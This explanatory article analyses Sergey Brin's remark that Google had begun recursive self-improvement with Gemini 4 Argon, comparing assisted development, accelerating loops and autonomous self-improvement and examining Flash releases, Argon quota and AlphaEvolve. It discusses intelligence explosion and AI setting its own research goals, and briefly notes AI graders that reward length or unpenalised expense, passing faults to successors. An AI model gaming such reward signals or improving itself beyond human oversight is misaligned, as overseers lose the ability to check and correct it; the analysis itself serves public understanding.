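# Sergey Brin's remarks on recursive self-improvement at the Gemini 4 Argon roundtable

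## Gemini 4 Argon and the meanings of recursive self-improvement

In mid-October 2026, Google shared a roundtable discussion about the making of Gemini 4 Argon, then its newest AI model. In the discussion, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on recursive self-improvement. He said Google's researchers and its Gemini models were now working together to build the next version.

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. The term covers everything from a model writing some of its successor's code, which is ordinary practice at AI companies in 2026, to a model designing and training its successor with hardly any people involved, which would be a turning point for the technology. How much Brin claimed depends on where his remarks fall in that range, and judging that requires knowing what Argon is and how companies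 make such models.

### Argon and the Flash models

Gemini is Google's family of general-purpose AI models, and Argon is the first model of its fourth generation (Moon, 2026, *Google's First Gemini 4 Model Is 'Argon'*). Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, announced Argon on September 30, 2026 as a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) for programming, office work and defence against cyberattacks (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

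Google released Argon in two steps. From September 30, the only outsiders with access were members of the Fairwind Program, through which Google gives vetted cybersecurity defenders early use of strong models. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, put the membership at more than 650 organisations. The general release followed on October 13, when Kavukcuoglu opened Argon to paying developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. According to Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*, subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans got the model in the Gemini app and in Search, and developers got it through the paid tier of Google's API.

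Riley reported that thousands of Google employees were already using Argon on the day it was announced, so a model can start work on its successors before anyone outside the company has tried it. Google also built Argon for long tasks, which matters for self-improvement because research and engineering jobs tend to be long. A model that can't stay on task for more than an hour can do only small parts of them. Argon can produce up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in one output, while earlier Gemini models were limited to 64,000.

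Brin's evidence, however, came from a different line of models, Google's faster and cheaper Flash series. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report on an earlier generation, presented the larger Pro and the smaller Flash as members of one family. Google released four numbered Flash models between Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026, and Argon. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates them to May 19 (3.5 Flash), July 21 (3.6), August 13 (3.7) and September 2 (3.8).

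The intervals shrink from nine weeks to about three, but the dates alone are weak evidence of an accelerating process. Releasing smaller improvements more often would produce the same pattern, and the dates mark each card's latest update, which may come some time after launch.

### How a company makes a model, and where another model can help

Work on a new model starts with research ideas, such as a change to the model's architecture, a new source of data, or a different way of training. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research into four activities: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments (which includes writing code and collecting datasets), running them, and analysing the results. Researchers do most of this at small scale, because a full-sized training run is too expensive to use on an untested idea.

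The ideas that survive go into the first large training run, called pre-training. Engineers assemble and filter an enormous body of text, code and other material, and the model learns to predict each next piece of it. After every batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the errors. The run occupies many chips for weeks or months. Lundy reports in *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* that Gemini 4 was in pre-training when Google's parent company, Alphabet, presented its second-quarter results in July 2026.

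Post-training comes next and shapes the model's skills and behaviour. The company trains the model on examples of good answers and on practice tasks, where a reward signal scores each attempt and so pushes the model towards whatever scores well. The company then evaluates the model for ability and danger, and releases it if the results are acceptable.

Existing models could do some of the work at nearly every one of these stages, and they already do at several. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists three large contributions at the leading companies: models write most of the research code, generate and filter pre-training data, and supply the reward signal in post-training. In post-training, the older model directly shapes its successor's character, because its scores decide which behaviour the training strengthens. There is less evidence about choosing research ideas. Chan and colleagues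 cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outdid human experts. They also think AI could monitor large training runs and catch failures, though they found little data on how well it does so.

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model for mathematics and search tasks, makes an unusually direct attempt to measure the difference between AI helping with a stage of development and AI running it. Nine core contributors each rated eleven kinds of task on a five-level scale, from AI that assists with single steps (level 1) to AI that also chooses the research objectives (level 5). Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4, at which AI plans and carries out the work within goals that people have set. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms was at level 2 and never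 rose above 3. Nine people rating their own project is a small sample, and Google's distribution could look different. The unevenness still matters, because "AI now does most of the work" can be true of the hours spent without being true of the decisions that determine how good the next model is.

It also limits how much faster the whole project can go. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, notes that less effort at one stage may raise productivity without shortening the development cycle. Suppose that programming takes up 30% of a project's time and that AI makes it ten times faster. Programming then takes 3% of the original time, and the whole project takes 73%, which makes it only about 1.4 times faster. Even instant programming would raise that figure only to 1.43. To go further, the models would have to speed up the other stages too, including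 the training runs, which depend more on chips than on labour.

### Three senses of the term

The idea of machines that improve machines dates back to at least 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

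Good's argument begins with a machine that already exceeds humans at everything. The current debate concerns models that are better than people at some parts of AI research and worse at others, so his conclusion does not follow directly for them. These models may help a little with the research, help more with each generation, or take it over. People now use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any of the three.

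| Sense | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| **Assisted development:** models do part of the work on their successors, under human direction | A model writes and debugs the code for an experiment that a researcher has designed | Records of the tasks that models did, and of how much correction their work needed |
| **Accelerating loop:** the models' help makes each round of progress faster than the last | One model helps cut the time to its successor from twelve months to nine; the successor, a better helper, cuts the next round to six | Equal steps of progress that take less and less time, after allowing for extra chips, money and staff |
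| **Autonomous self-improvement:** models build more capable successors with minimal human guidance | A team of AI agents chooses research goals, trains a stronger model and hands the work over to it | Whole development cycles in which people neither set the research goals nor validated the results along the way |

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes almost the same distinctions: AI can assist research, improvements in AI can strengthen that assistance, and the research process can become autonomous enough to sustain the improvement.

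Assisted development is the easiest to establish, and nobody seriously disputes that it happens at the leading companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes staff who delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and some who delegate all their coding.

AI can speed up development without creating an accelerating loop. If AI help shortens every development cycle from twelve months to nine and the cycles then stay at nine, the company has gained a useful tool, but the gains don't compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out to find the point at which ordinary acceleration becomes self-amplifying. Progress tends to get harder as researchers use up the easier discoveries. The paper defines recursive criticality as the threshold at which a small improvement in AI's research ability raises research productivity enough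 to outweigh that growing difficulty.

In a simplified version of the threshold, each gain in research ability helps build a better model, which leads to a further gain *r* times as large. If *r* is 0.5, a first gain of 10 points brings 5 more, then 2.5, and the total approaches 20. If *r* is 1.2, the gains run 10, 12, 14.4 and keep growing. The models may be equally intelligent in both cases. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* accordingly ties the transition to a stability boundary in the research system rather than, as Good did, to a level of intelligence. A loop could begin with models well short of Good's ultraintelligent machine, and might not begin even with models that surpass people at many research tasks.

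Past the threshold, growth could be extreme. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), discusses hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Mathematically, the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. The report adds that frictions in real systems usually flatten such curves long before then, and that nobody knows where the frictions would set in for automated AI research.

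Even a real acceleration in AI progress would not show that self-improvement caused it, because progress has other causes. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, that spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". These are trends of the past decade, and for most of that time models could not do much research. A company's models can therefore improve quickly, and even faster than before, while contributing little to the change themselves. The strongest evidence for a self-improvement loop would be a rise in the contribution from algorithms that more staff and more experiments could not explain, because help with research affects algorithms most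 directly.

Autonomy is separate from speed. Progress could accelerate sharply while people steered every step, and a fully autonomous system could in principle progress more slowly than a good human team. The *ZGCM-1* scale draws the line at who sets the objectives. An AI at level 4 works independently towards goals chosen by people, and only an AI at level 5 identifies the research objectives itself and coordinates the work across stages. By that standard, a company whose models write all of its code but whose researchers decide what to try next has not reached autonomous self-improvement.

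Journalists and companies seldom say which sense they mean. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reserved "full" RSI for the point at which AI can repeatedly help build stronger successors "with minimal human guidance". It said the industry was not there yet because people still selected research goals, validated results and ran the computing infrastructure. Efrati, in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'*, similarly defined the term as AI that automatically creates better versions of itself. Genewein and colleagues use it much more broadly, including AI that creates or curates training data for the next generation, and think it plausible that this is already happening. An earlier Axios article, *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, applied the phrase to models that keep learning after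 their training ends, which need not involve building a successor.

Coverage of Brin's remarks used a meaning of RSI from the middle of the range. 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Business Insider story, explained RSI as a flywheel, a cycle in which AI helps to develop better AI and new models arrive faster and faster. A note in *谷歌布林重磅发声* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gave the same explanation. In both cases, the explanation is the reporters' own. Brin's remark that researchers and models were building the next version together would be true even if the models only assisted development. 凤凰网 also reported him as saying that AI development inside Google was speeding up, which suggests an accelerating loop but does not establish that the models were the cause.

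## What Brin said at the roundtable, and the setting

### The record of the discussion

The two Chinese reports on the roundtable, from 凤凰网 and IT之家, retell the same article, which the American news site Business Insider published on October 15, 2026. Their agreement on a point shows that Business Insider reported it, but does not independently confirm that Brin said it.

凤凰网 reported early on Friday, October 16, Beijing time, that Google had shared the discussion on Wednesday. That was October 14, one day after Kavukcuoglu opened Argon to the public. Google must have recorded the discussion earlier, because Brin talked about where the company would be by the time people saw the video about Argon's launch. The recording date is unknown, but if he spoke before the September 30 announcement, his account of current work describes Google in September.

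The format is almost as uncertain. 凤凰网 describes a roundtable about how Google developed Argon, and Brin's reference to a video suggests that Google filmed it. Neither Chinese report names another participant or says who led the conversation, how long it lasted or whether Google edited it. The missing questions matter because a statement that Google is starting on RSI would mean something different as a prepared line in a launch video than as a cautious answer to a colleague who had just asked whether the company had achieved it yet.

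The reports also make it hard to tell who said what. Both follow Brin's remarks with a passage from Google's safety report, and 凤凰网 adds a DeepMind colleague's post on X, so a hurried reader could mistake either for part of the discussion. They also differ on who said that a key moment in self-improvement was approaching. 凤凰网 presents this as Business Insider's own suggestion, qualified with "may", while IT之家 presents it as Brin's statement and omits the "may". 凤凰网's version is more likely to be right, because the sentence is a typical opening for a news story and both reports go on to attribute a more definite claim to Brin, that the process has already started.

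### The five remarks

Brin's broadest remark was that AI development inside Google was speeding up. Of the three senses of RSI, this fits the accelerating loop best. The remark, as reported, includes no figure or starting point. He could have meant that development was faster than in the spring or than a year ago, and he could have been referring to the release schedule or to how quickly the models were improving. The remark can't be checked without knowing which he meant.

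As evidence, Brin pointed to the Flash models that Google released before Gemini 4. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, contrasted those releases with the absence of a larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. The coverage doesn't explain why Brin considered the Flash models evidence. He may have meant that each one helped build the next, which would be assisted development. Or he may have been referring to the speed of the releases, which would be an argument for an accelerating loop.

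If he meant the speed, there is another explanation. According to 龙, in *RSI时代将至*, a Chinese financial-news analysis from September, Google had several candidates for 3.5 Pro but rejected them all because they weren't enough better than the Flash models. Gemini 4 was still in post-training. On this account, the Flash models came out in rapid succession partly because Google had nothing larger ready to release. Both explanations can be true, since help from AI could be one reason the Flash models had caught up with the Pro candidates.

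The DeepMind researcher Yao Shunyu (姚顺宇) connected these models with RSI before Brin did. When Google released 3.8 Flash on September 2, 龙 reports, Yao called it a small step for the model and a giant leap for RSI. His comment makes it less likely that Brin was improvising, but it is no more specific than Brin's about what the model had contributed.

The remark that made the news was that Google was starting on RSI. Both Chinese reports include the word for "starting" (开始) in their quotations from Brin, so the qualification is very probably his. A company that is starting on RSI may have completed the loop once or only set up the first part of it. The remark is consistent with an early accelerating loop. It would also be true of assisted development if Brin uses "RSI" as broadly as some of his DeepMind colleagues do.

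Google's wording had changed slightly in the preceding weeks. At the beginning of September, Shao reported that the company said it was "getting close" to recursive self-improvement, and by mid-October Brin said it was starting. Something may have happened in between, such as Argon becoming good enough to take on more of the work, or Brin may just have described the same situation in different words.

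Brin describes the working arrangement more concretely, saying in 凤凰网's translation that Google's researchers and the model have now begun to work together to build the next version. This is assisted development, which counts against autonomous self-improvement. Chinese nouns have no plural ending, so his original words could have referred to one model, presumably Argon, or to Gemini models in general. "Work together" could also describe almost any division of labour, from a model fixing errors in a researcher's code to one running experiments for days while the researcher waits for results.

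Finally, Brin said he was excited by the pace of Google's teams, and that by the time people saw the video Google would be several models further on. The second remark describes a delay between building a model and releasing it, which doesn't require acceleration. If a company finishes a new internal model every three weeks and takes nine weeks to test, film and release each one, it will always be three models ahead of what the public sees, even if its pace never changes. It is also unclear what Brin counted as a model. Google could easily reach several if he included smaller Flash models and experimental versions that are never released. The remark is consistent with all three senses of RSI, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

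Brin's public claim is also more modest than Google's reported goal. 龙 quotes an internal memo that calls for turning the company's coding model into a fully automated AI researcher and closing the whole research loop, which would be autonomous self-improvement or close to it. Nothing in the reported remarks suggests that Brin thought Google had achieved this.

### Treadmill, loop or path

Several versions of Brin's remark about starting on RSI have circulated, and the small differences between them change how strong his claim seems.

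| Where it appears | Chinese wording | Literal translation |
|---|---|---|
| IT之家, article | 开始踏上 RSI 的跑步机 | starting to step onto the RSI treadmill |
| 凤凰网, article | 开始踏上RSI的循环之路 | starting to step onto the looping path of RSI |
| 凤凰网, summary for shared links | 公司已踏上RSI循环之路 | the company has stepped onto the path of the RSI loop |
| 凤凰网, headline | 模型踏上自我改进之路 | models step onto the path of self-improvement |

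Both articles put the phrase in quotation marks, as Brin's own words, so at least one of them translated freely. The treadmill is probably the original. A translator might well replace a treadmill with a loop, because readers expect a loop in an explanation of RSI, but it is hard to see why one would do the reverse. Scholars who compare old manuscripts prefer the harder reading for the same reason, since copyists tend to smooth out oddities. The verb also supports the treadmill. All four versions use 踏上, "to step onto", which fits a treadmill better than a loop and would explain why 凤凰网 had to add a path.

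This is still an inference from two translations. Any English quotation about a treadmill that relies on it is a translation of a translation.

A treadmill suggests continuous effort, one model after another without a rest, but it can run at a constant speed. Brin more likely used this image than that of a loop, in which each round feeds the next, so his remark gives less support to the idea that each generation speeds up the next. In English, a treadmill can also suggest running without getting anywhere, but Brin was pleased with the pace and is very unlikely to have meant that.

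The other differences all make the claim stronger. The body of 凤凰网's article says the company is starting to take the step, the summary says it has already started, and the headline attributes the step to the models instead of the company. IT之家's headline goes further and says AI is beginning to build itself, although its article reports Brin saying only that AI has begun to take part in building its next generation. Someone who read only the headlines would think Brin had announced autonomous self-improvement.

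### Brin's role in Gemini

Brin works daily on the project he was describing, though he had planned to spend these years differently. He stepped down as president of Alphabet in 2019 and expected to study physics in cafés, he told an audience at Stanford University's School of Engineering in December 2025, but the pandemic closed the cafés. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that he was "spiraling" and losing his sharpness, so when Google let small numbers of employees back into its offices, he returned and worked on what became Gemini. The Stanford event closed the engineering school's centennial year, and STVP (2025), Stanford's centre for technology entrepreneurship, published a transcript.

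Brin's role is hands-on. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, reported DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis as saying that Brin was deep in the details and writing code. By September 2026 Brin had set up his office in a converted micro-kitchen, one of the small staff kitchens at Google's headquarters. Fraga (2026), in *Sergey Brin transforma microcozinha em centro de comando da corrida de IA*, called it a command centre and saw Brin's return to daily work with researchers as a sign of a deep change in Google's strategy.

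新智元's *谷歌DeepMind，已经破解RSI?*, a Chinese article, relays more detail from a Business Insider report of September 9. Brin sits at a U-shaped table next to Kavukcuoglu, who runs DeepMind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, works there several times a week. One employee told Business Insider that the kitchen existed to avoid company politics. A former employee said that Brin wanted to run Gemini like a start-up.

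According to the same article, Brin also intervened in the allocation of chips and gave the Gemini team a way to get computing power outside the formal process. He cut resources for a chip project led by Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers. He pushed through a programme that monitors some employees as they write code and uses the data to improve Gemini's programming. 新智元 also cites an August Reuters report that Brin told staff at an April meeting that DeepMind should move faster and shift its resources towards RSI. This account is second-hand, and much of it relies on unnamed employees. The push towards RSI is the best supported part, since two news organisations reported it.

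The extra chips make Brin's claim about speed harder to assess, because more computing power would speed up the Gemini team's progress even if the models helped no more than before. The reported facts don't include how much computing power he moved or when, so we can't tell from them how large this effect was.

Google's work on Gemini's coding ability was closely tied to its pursuit of RSI. Brin has conceded that Google was late on coding. 龙 describes a special coding team under DeepMind's chief technology officer, overseen directly by Brin, and reports that Google hired Barret Zoph, OpenAI's former head of post-training, to run reinforcement learning (training by reward) and post-training. Catching up in coding would win customers and give Google's researchers a better assistant, because much of the help that models give with AI research is writing code. A company that starts behind in coding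 may therefore get a one-time speed-up as it catches up, and someone working there could easily mistake this for the start of an accelerating loop.

Google was also behind in its largest models, and at the start of September Shao reported that it was slipping further behind its rivals. A month later, two days after Google announced Argon, Fortune's newsletter ran the headline *Google's journey back to the AI frontier* (Oreskovic, 2026). The roundtable was part of that recovery. Google used it to present the model it hoped would show that it had caught up. By making a claim about RSI, the company would also tell customers and prospective employees that it expected to stay at the frontier.

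In mid-September, a rumour spread online that DeepMind had already achieved RSI. It started with a hint from an anonymous account and a screenshot that appeared to show a Google model with "rsi" in its name. Nobody had verified the screenshot, and 新智元 acknowledged that the name might belong to an internal test or be a prank. Even a genuine screenshot would show only that somebody at Google had given a model that label, not what the model could do. A month later, Brin described researchers and models working together, which doesn't fit the more dramatic versions of the rumour.

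### What Brin had said before

Brin already had large ambitions for Gemini in May 2025, when he made an unscheduled appearance in the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's on-stage interview with Hassabis at Google's annual developer conference. "We fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI," Brin said, according to VentureBeat. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at all kinds of intellectual work.

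Hassabis and Brin also discussed where further progress would come from. Hassabis wanted to push existing techniques as far as possible while looking for new ones, and thought that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. He spoke of promising ideas that "we're cooking up". Brin agreed about combining algorithms and scale, saying "It takes both," according to the transcript published by The Singju Post. In this exchange, they described new ideas as coming from Google's researchers, with machines supplying the computing power. Seventeen months later, at the roundtable, Brin described the models as working on the next version alongside the researchers.

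By the middle of 2026, Brin's own attention had shifted to self-improvement. At a session at AGI House, a Silicon Valley meeting place for AI developers, he took a question about world models, which learn to predict how an environment will behave. He said his listeners had probably spent more time with Google's new Omni model than he had, because "I'm deep into self-improvement game". Search Engine Journal published the exchange in June. Because the comment was offhand, it is a fairly good guide to how he was spending his time, but he made no claim about how well the work was going.

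These statements move from a goal for Gemini, to a personal preoccupation, to a description of what the company is doing. A real change in the models' abilities would produce that sequence, but so would an internal campaign in which Google's leaders called for RSI and, after several months of extra chips and attention, people there were ready to report some. The reports of Brin's April meeting with staff and his pressure on them in September suggest there was such a campaign, which may have succeeded in producing RSI.

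### How his interests bear on the claim

Google also has a financial reason to believe in RSI. Discussing the AI industry's enormous capital expenditure, most of which goes on data centres and chips, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, told the Agentic AI Summit in August 2026 that RSI was a "key part of the investment thesis". Efrati understood him to mean that RSI has to happen for the spending to pay off. If so, evidence that it has begun is valuable to any company that needs investors to tolerate the cost. Brin is one of Alphabet's largest shareholders. He had also argued for moving resources in this direction, so at the roundtable he was partly reporting on the success of his own policy.

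The definition of RSI also matters to the investment case. Models that assist researchers save a company some labour and time, but the spending Sekhon discussed needs a larger return, which an accelerating loop or autonomous self-improvement could provide. When an executive says RSI without specifying which sense he means, investors may assume he means one that would justify the spending, though the available evidence supports only assisted development.

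These interests give more reason to doubt some of Brin's remarks than others. He works beside the people who build Gemini, so he is in a good position to know whether they use its models to build the next version. He would also have little reason to make this up, since thousands of Google employees would know it was false and the practice is common across the industry. His claim that development is speeding up is more open to bias. To judge it, he would have to compare periods in which the number of chips, the staff and the priorities all changed, partly on his own orders, and enthusiasm can easily distort that comparison.

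According to 新智元, Business Insider reported in September that Brin was dissatisfied with the speed of Gemini's progress, about five weeks before Google shared a video in which he was excited by it. Argon's completion may have changed his mind. He may also have understated his satisfaction to press his staff to work faster, or overstated it for the product launch.

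## How Gemini models help build later Gemini models

Details of work that a model did for its successor are better evidence than anyone's impression of the pace. It helps to compare the reported examples by which stage of development the work affects, what the model does, who sets the goal and checks the result, and whether the result goes into a later Gemini. The last criterion excludes work that may be difficult, such as repairing a customer's software, unless Google uses the result to develop a later Gemini.

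Coverage of the roundtable includes two examples from Brin: the Flash models, and researchers working together with the model. The other examples come from his colleagues, Google's publications and later reporting.

### The Flash models

Google made a more specific claim about the Flash line when it released Gemini 3.8 Flash, six weeks before it shared the roundtable. In *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, Doshi and Popa (2026) presented the model as an advance in agentic work and cybersecurity. Shao reported that Google also said long-running loops of AI agents had "further accelerated" it, and that these loops "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models".

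The September loops went beyond Google's earlier claims because they worked on Gemini itself. In May, according to Shao, the company used the phrase "self-improvement loop" for two agents that built and played a game. In August it described three agents that helped train a robotics model.

The reported wording leaves out the steps, but such a loop would probably start with an agent giving the current model a few thousand programming tasks and looking for a pattern in the failures. If the model often fixed a bug but broke something else in the same file, the agent would write new exercises that reward only clean fixes, start a short training run, and test the result. If the new version did better without getting worse elsewhere, it would become the starting point for the next round. People could approve every step or look only at the final scores, and Google's statement fits both. The word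 "further" suggests that the loops added to progress already coming from elsewhere.

Google built 3.8 Flash on 3.7 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). Companies routinely continue training an existing model, and using the old model as a starting point is a weaker kind of help than having it do development work. Starting from 3.7 Flash let Google skip pre-training, which probably explains much of why the two releases were only three weeks apart. Only the statement about agent loops suggests that AI did some of the development work.

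Model size also affects the pace of releases. Shao writes that people cited by the Wall Street Journal said Flash models need less computing power to modify, so several research teams can test different approaches at once. Huxiu's Chinese-language article *谷歌发布Gemini 3.8 Flash，强化Agent与编程能力，三周内第三次迭代* (2026) adds that each change to a Pro model uses many chips and requires coordination between teams. People working in parallel could therefore account for the rapid Flash releases without any help from agents.

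Shorter trials would also let the agents make progress faster. Suppose a loop needs twenty attempts to find a useful change. If each attempt takes a day on a small model and a week on a large one, the loop takes under three weeks on the small model and almost five months on the large one. Shao, too, raises the possibility that these methods work more easily on Flash than on Pro. If so, success with the Flash models would be weak evidence of how much Google's models can help improve a model of Argon's size.

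Gemini 3.8 Flash passed about 74% of scored runs on DeepSWE v1.1, which tests whether an agent can turn a short request into a working change to existing software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did about as well, but its attempts cost $11.84 on average, compared with $2.36 for 3.8 Flash. Shao reports that 3.8 Flash cost about 40% more per task than 3.7 Flash at the same price per token, because it wrote 30% more and took more turns. Some of the improvement over 3.7 Flash therefore probably came from working longer on each task. A training loop that rewards success without penalizing expense would tend to produce such a model.

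The progress was also uneven. When 3.8 Flash had to build a scene of New York City in a test described by Huxiu, it placed six trees where Opus 5 placed 1,840. It also ignored several explicit requirements and added features nobody had requested. The difference may be partly because programming tasks with automatic checks give a loop a clearer signal to improve on than a city scene does.

None of this shows that a Flash model worked on Argon, and the reports of Brin's remarks don't include any such link. Argon's generation was already in pre-training in July and in post-training by early September, so 3.8 Flash could have helped with the post-training but came too late to influence the architecture, unless Google had a usable version long before the release.

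### Researchers and the model together

Brin's other example is that researchers and the model now build the next version together. This answers one of the four questions by definition, because the purpose of the work is a later Gemini. It doesn't answer the other three, beyond the fact that people take part.

Shao writes that Brin, in an earlier internal memo that The Information obtained, urged Google to turn its models into "primary developers" of code and told employees that better coding was a step towards AI that could improve itself. If the joint work follows that plan, a researcher would describe an experiment, and the model would write the code, start the run, fix any crashes and report the result.

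Suppose a researcher suspects that a set of training exercises contains too many near-copies. The model writes a program to find them, trains one small model on the full set and another on the reduced set, and compares their scores. It may do nine-tenths of the work, measured in hours. The researcher still chose the question and has to decide whether a half-point difference is real and worth acting on. Google's safety report supports this account for code, since people review changes before Google accepts them.

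How impressive this is depends largely on facts Google has not disclosed: what share of its experiments a model runs from start to finish, how often researchers throw the results away, and whether any idea that a model proposed went into Argon. The last would be the most informative, because *ZGCM-1* rates AI's autonomy as low in designing architectures and learning algorithms, where a good idea can improve every later model.

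Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, published at the end of November, goes further than Brin did. It reports that AI agents already control part of the computing resources Google uses to develop the next generations of Gemini. "Control" could mean that agents have their own allocation of chips and run experiments without a researcher approving each one, or only that they start and stop jobs within a plan people wrote. The size of their share also matters. The report appeared more than six weeks after the roundtable, so it may describe an arrangement that did not exist when Brin spoke.

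### Vihan Jain's post about Argon quota

Vihan Jain, who according to 凤凰网 leads Gemini's RSI work at DeepMind, wrote on X that when your post-training requests move from raw chips to Argon quota, you know the RSI flywheel has shifted into a new gear. The post was separate from the roundtable, but 凤凰网 quoted it in Chinese translation and took it as agreement with Brin.

A quota limits how many requests a team may send the model, or how many tokens it may have the model write, in a given period. Post-training teams used to need chips mainly to run their own training. The way post-training works suggests three reasons for them to want Argon as well, though Jain's reported remarks don't include any of them.

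First, Argon can write practice tasks for training a new model, along with worked solutions for it to imitate. It can then make the tasks harder as the new model improves, which would otherwise take a large staff of specialists.

Grading probably uses even more of the allowance. A program can check whether code runs or a sum is right, but it can't judge whether a legal summary is fair or a research plan is sensible. A strong model can at least estimate this. If a team has 10,000 such tasks and lets the new model try each one sixteen times, so that training can favour its better attempts, one pass produces 160,000 attempts to grade. Human graders could not keep up, but a model can grade them in hours if the team has enough quota.

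Argon could also act as a research assistant, writing the code for an experiment, monitoring the run and analysing the results. This use is closest to Brin's description of joint work. It would also matter most in assessing RSI, because a model that only grades attempts can improve training without helping to decide how to train.

Argon runs on chips, so a request for quota is an indirect request for computing power. Training the new model also takes computing power. For a sense of scale, one post-training task from OpenRSI, a research community that tests AI agents on model development, takes 20,864 hours of Nvidia H100 time per run, or about 21 hours on a thousand of the chips. If Jain's colleagues really have moved from one kind of request to the other, the change is in how they want to use the chips.

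That could still be good evidence. A team that gives up training capacity to get more of Argon's time must value Argon's work more than a longer training run, and people's choices about scarce resources are better evidence than their praise. But the post doesn't establish that any team gave up chips. A team might have to ask for Argon quota simply because customers wanted the same chips. Shao reports that Google's computing supply was already short in the second quarter, when traffic from outside developers rose from 16 billion to 22 billion tokens a minute.

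If Argon does grade its successor's work, it can pass on its faults as well as its skills. A grader that scores long answers slightly too high will train a model that writes long answers, and that model may overrate length even more when it is used as a grader. The usual protection is to compare the grades with something outside the loop, such as human ratings or tests that run the code. How Google does this matters more than how much quota its teams request, but Jain's one-sentence post doesn't explain it.

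### AlphaEvolve and one per cent of training time

The best documented case predates Argon by more than a year. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses Gemini models to search for better computer programs. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger et al., 2025) gives figures for the agent's effect on Gemini's training.

An engineer first supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that runs and scores each version of the first. AlphaEvolve then picks some earlier versions from its database and shows them to Gemini with their scores, and Gemini proposes edits. The evaluator runs and scores the edited program, and AlphaEvolve adds promising versions to the database, including some unusual ones so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early. Then the cycle repeats.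 The 2025 system used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many suggestions quickly and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

The method depends on the evaluator. Even if Gemini generates a hundred bad edits for every good one, the bad ones waste only the time it takes to run them, because nobody has to read them.

In Gemini's case, the target was a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the chips. Training a model consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers, and this kernel did that multiplication. A chip's fastest memory can't hold whole matrices, so the kernel cuts them into tiles. The tiles have to fit in that memory, but making them too small wastes time on moving data. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, and Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it.

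AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, scoring each candidate by how long the kernel took to run on Google's own chips. The answers stayed correct because the rule changed only how the kernel divided up the work. The researchers collected real grid shapes from the kernel's users, gave half to the search, and kept the other half to test whether the new rule worked on shapes the search had not used.

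The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the engineers' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. The search took days instead of the months experts would have needed.

A kernel that runs 23% faster needs 1/1.23, or about 81%, of its old time, which saves 19%. If that cut total training time by 1%, the kernel must originally have taken up only about 5% of the total. Even making it infinitely fast would have saved no more than that 5%.

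A 1% saving shortens a hundred-day training run by one day. Google would need 69 improvements of that size to halve the training time. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it grows by 1% about every day and a half. The saving is worthwhile on a run that uses thousands of chips, but it has almost no effect on the rate of progress.

If the search replaced three months of engineers' work with five days, that job went eighteen times faster. An engineer could truthfully report that speed-up even though the project shortened Gemini's training by 1%, so figures for single tasks are a poor guide to how fast the models improve.

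AlphaEvolve completed a loop in which Gemini models found a change that made later Gemini models 1% cheaper to train. But a saving that small makes the Gemini used in the next search only very slightly better, so the loop hardly accelerates. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and wrote that they took months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

Their other results help Gemini less directly. A new rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average, but the Gemini team benefits only if it gets some of that capacity.

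A few days after the announcement, the interviewer asked Hassabis whether he was trying to cause an intelligence explosion. "No, not an uncontrolled one," he answered, in the version Kantrowitz (2025) published as *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*. Hassabis called AlphaEvolve an interesting first experiment. He knew self-improvement could work because DeepMind's AlphaZero had started from random play and learned chess and Go within a day. But he said that games are small and well described, and that it remained to be seen whether the approach could work more generally.

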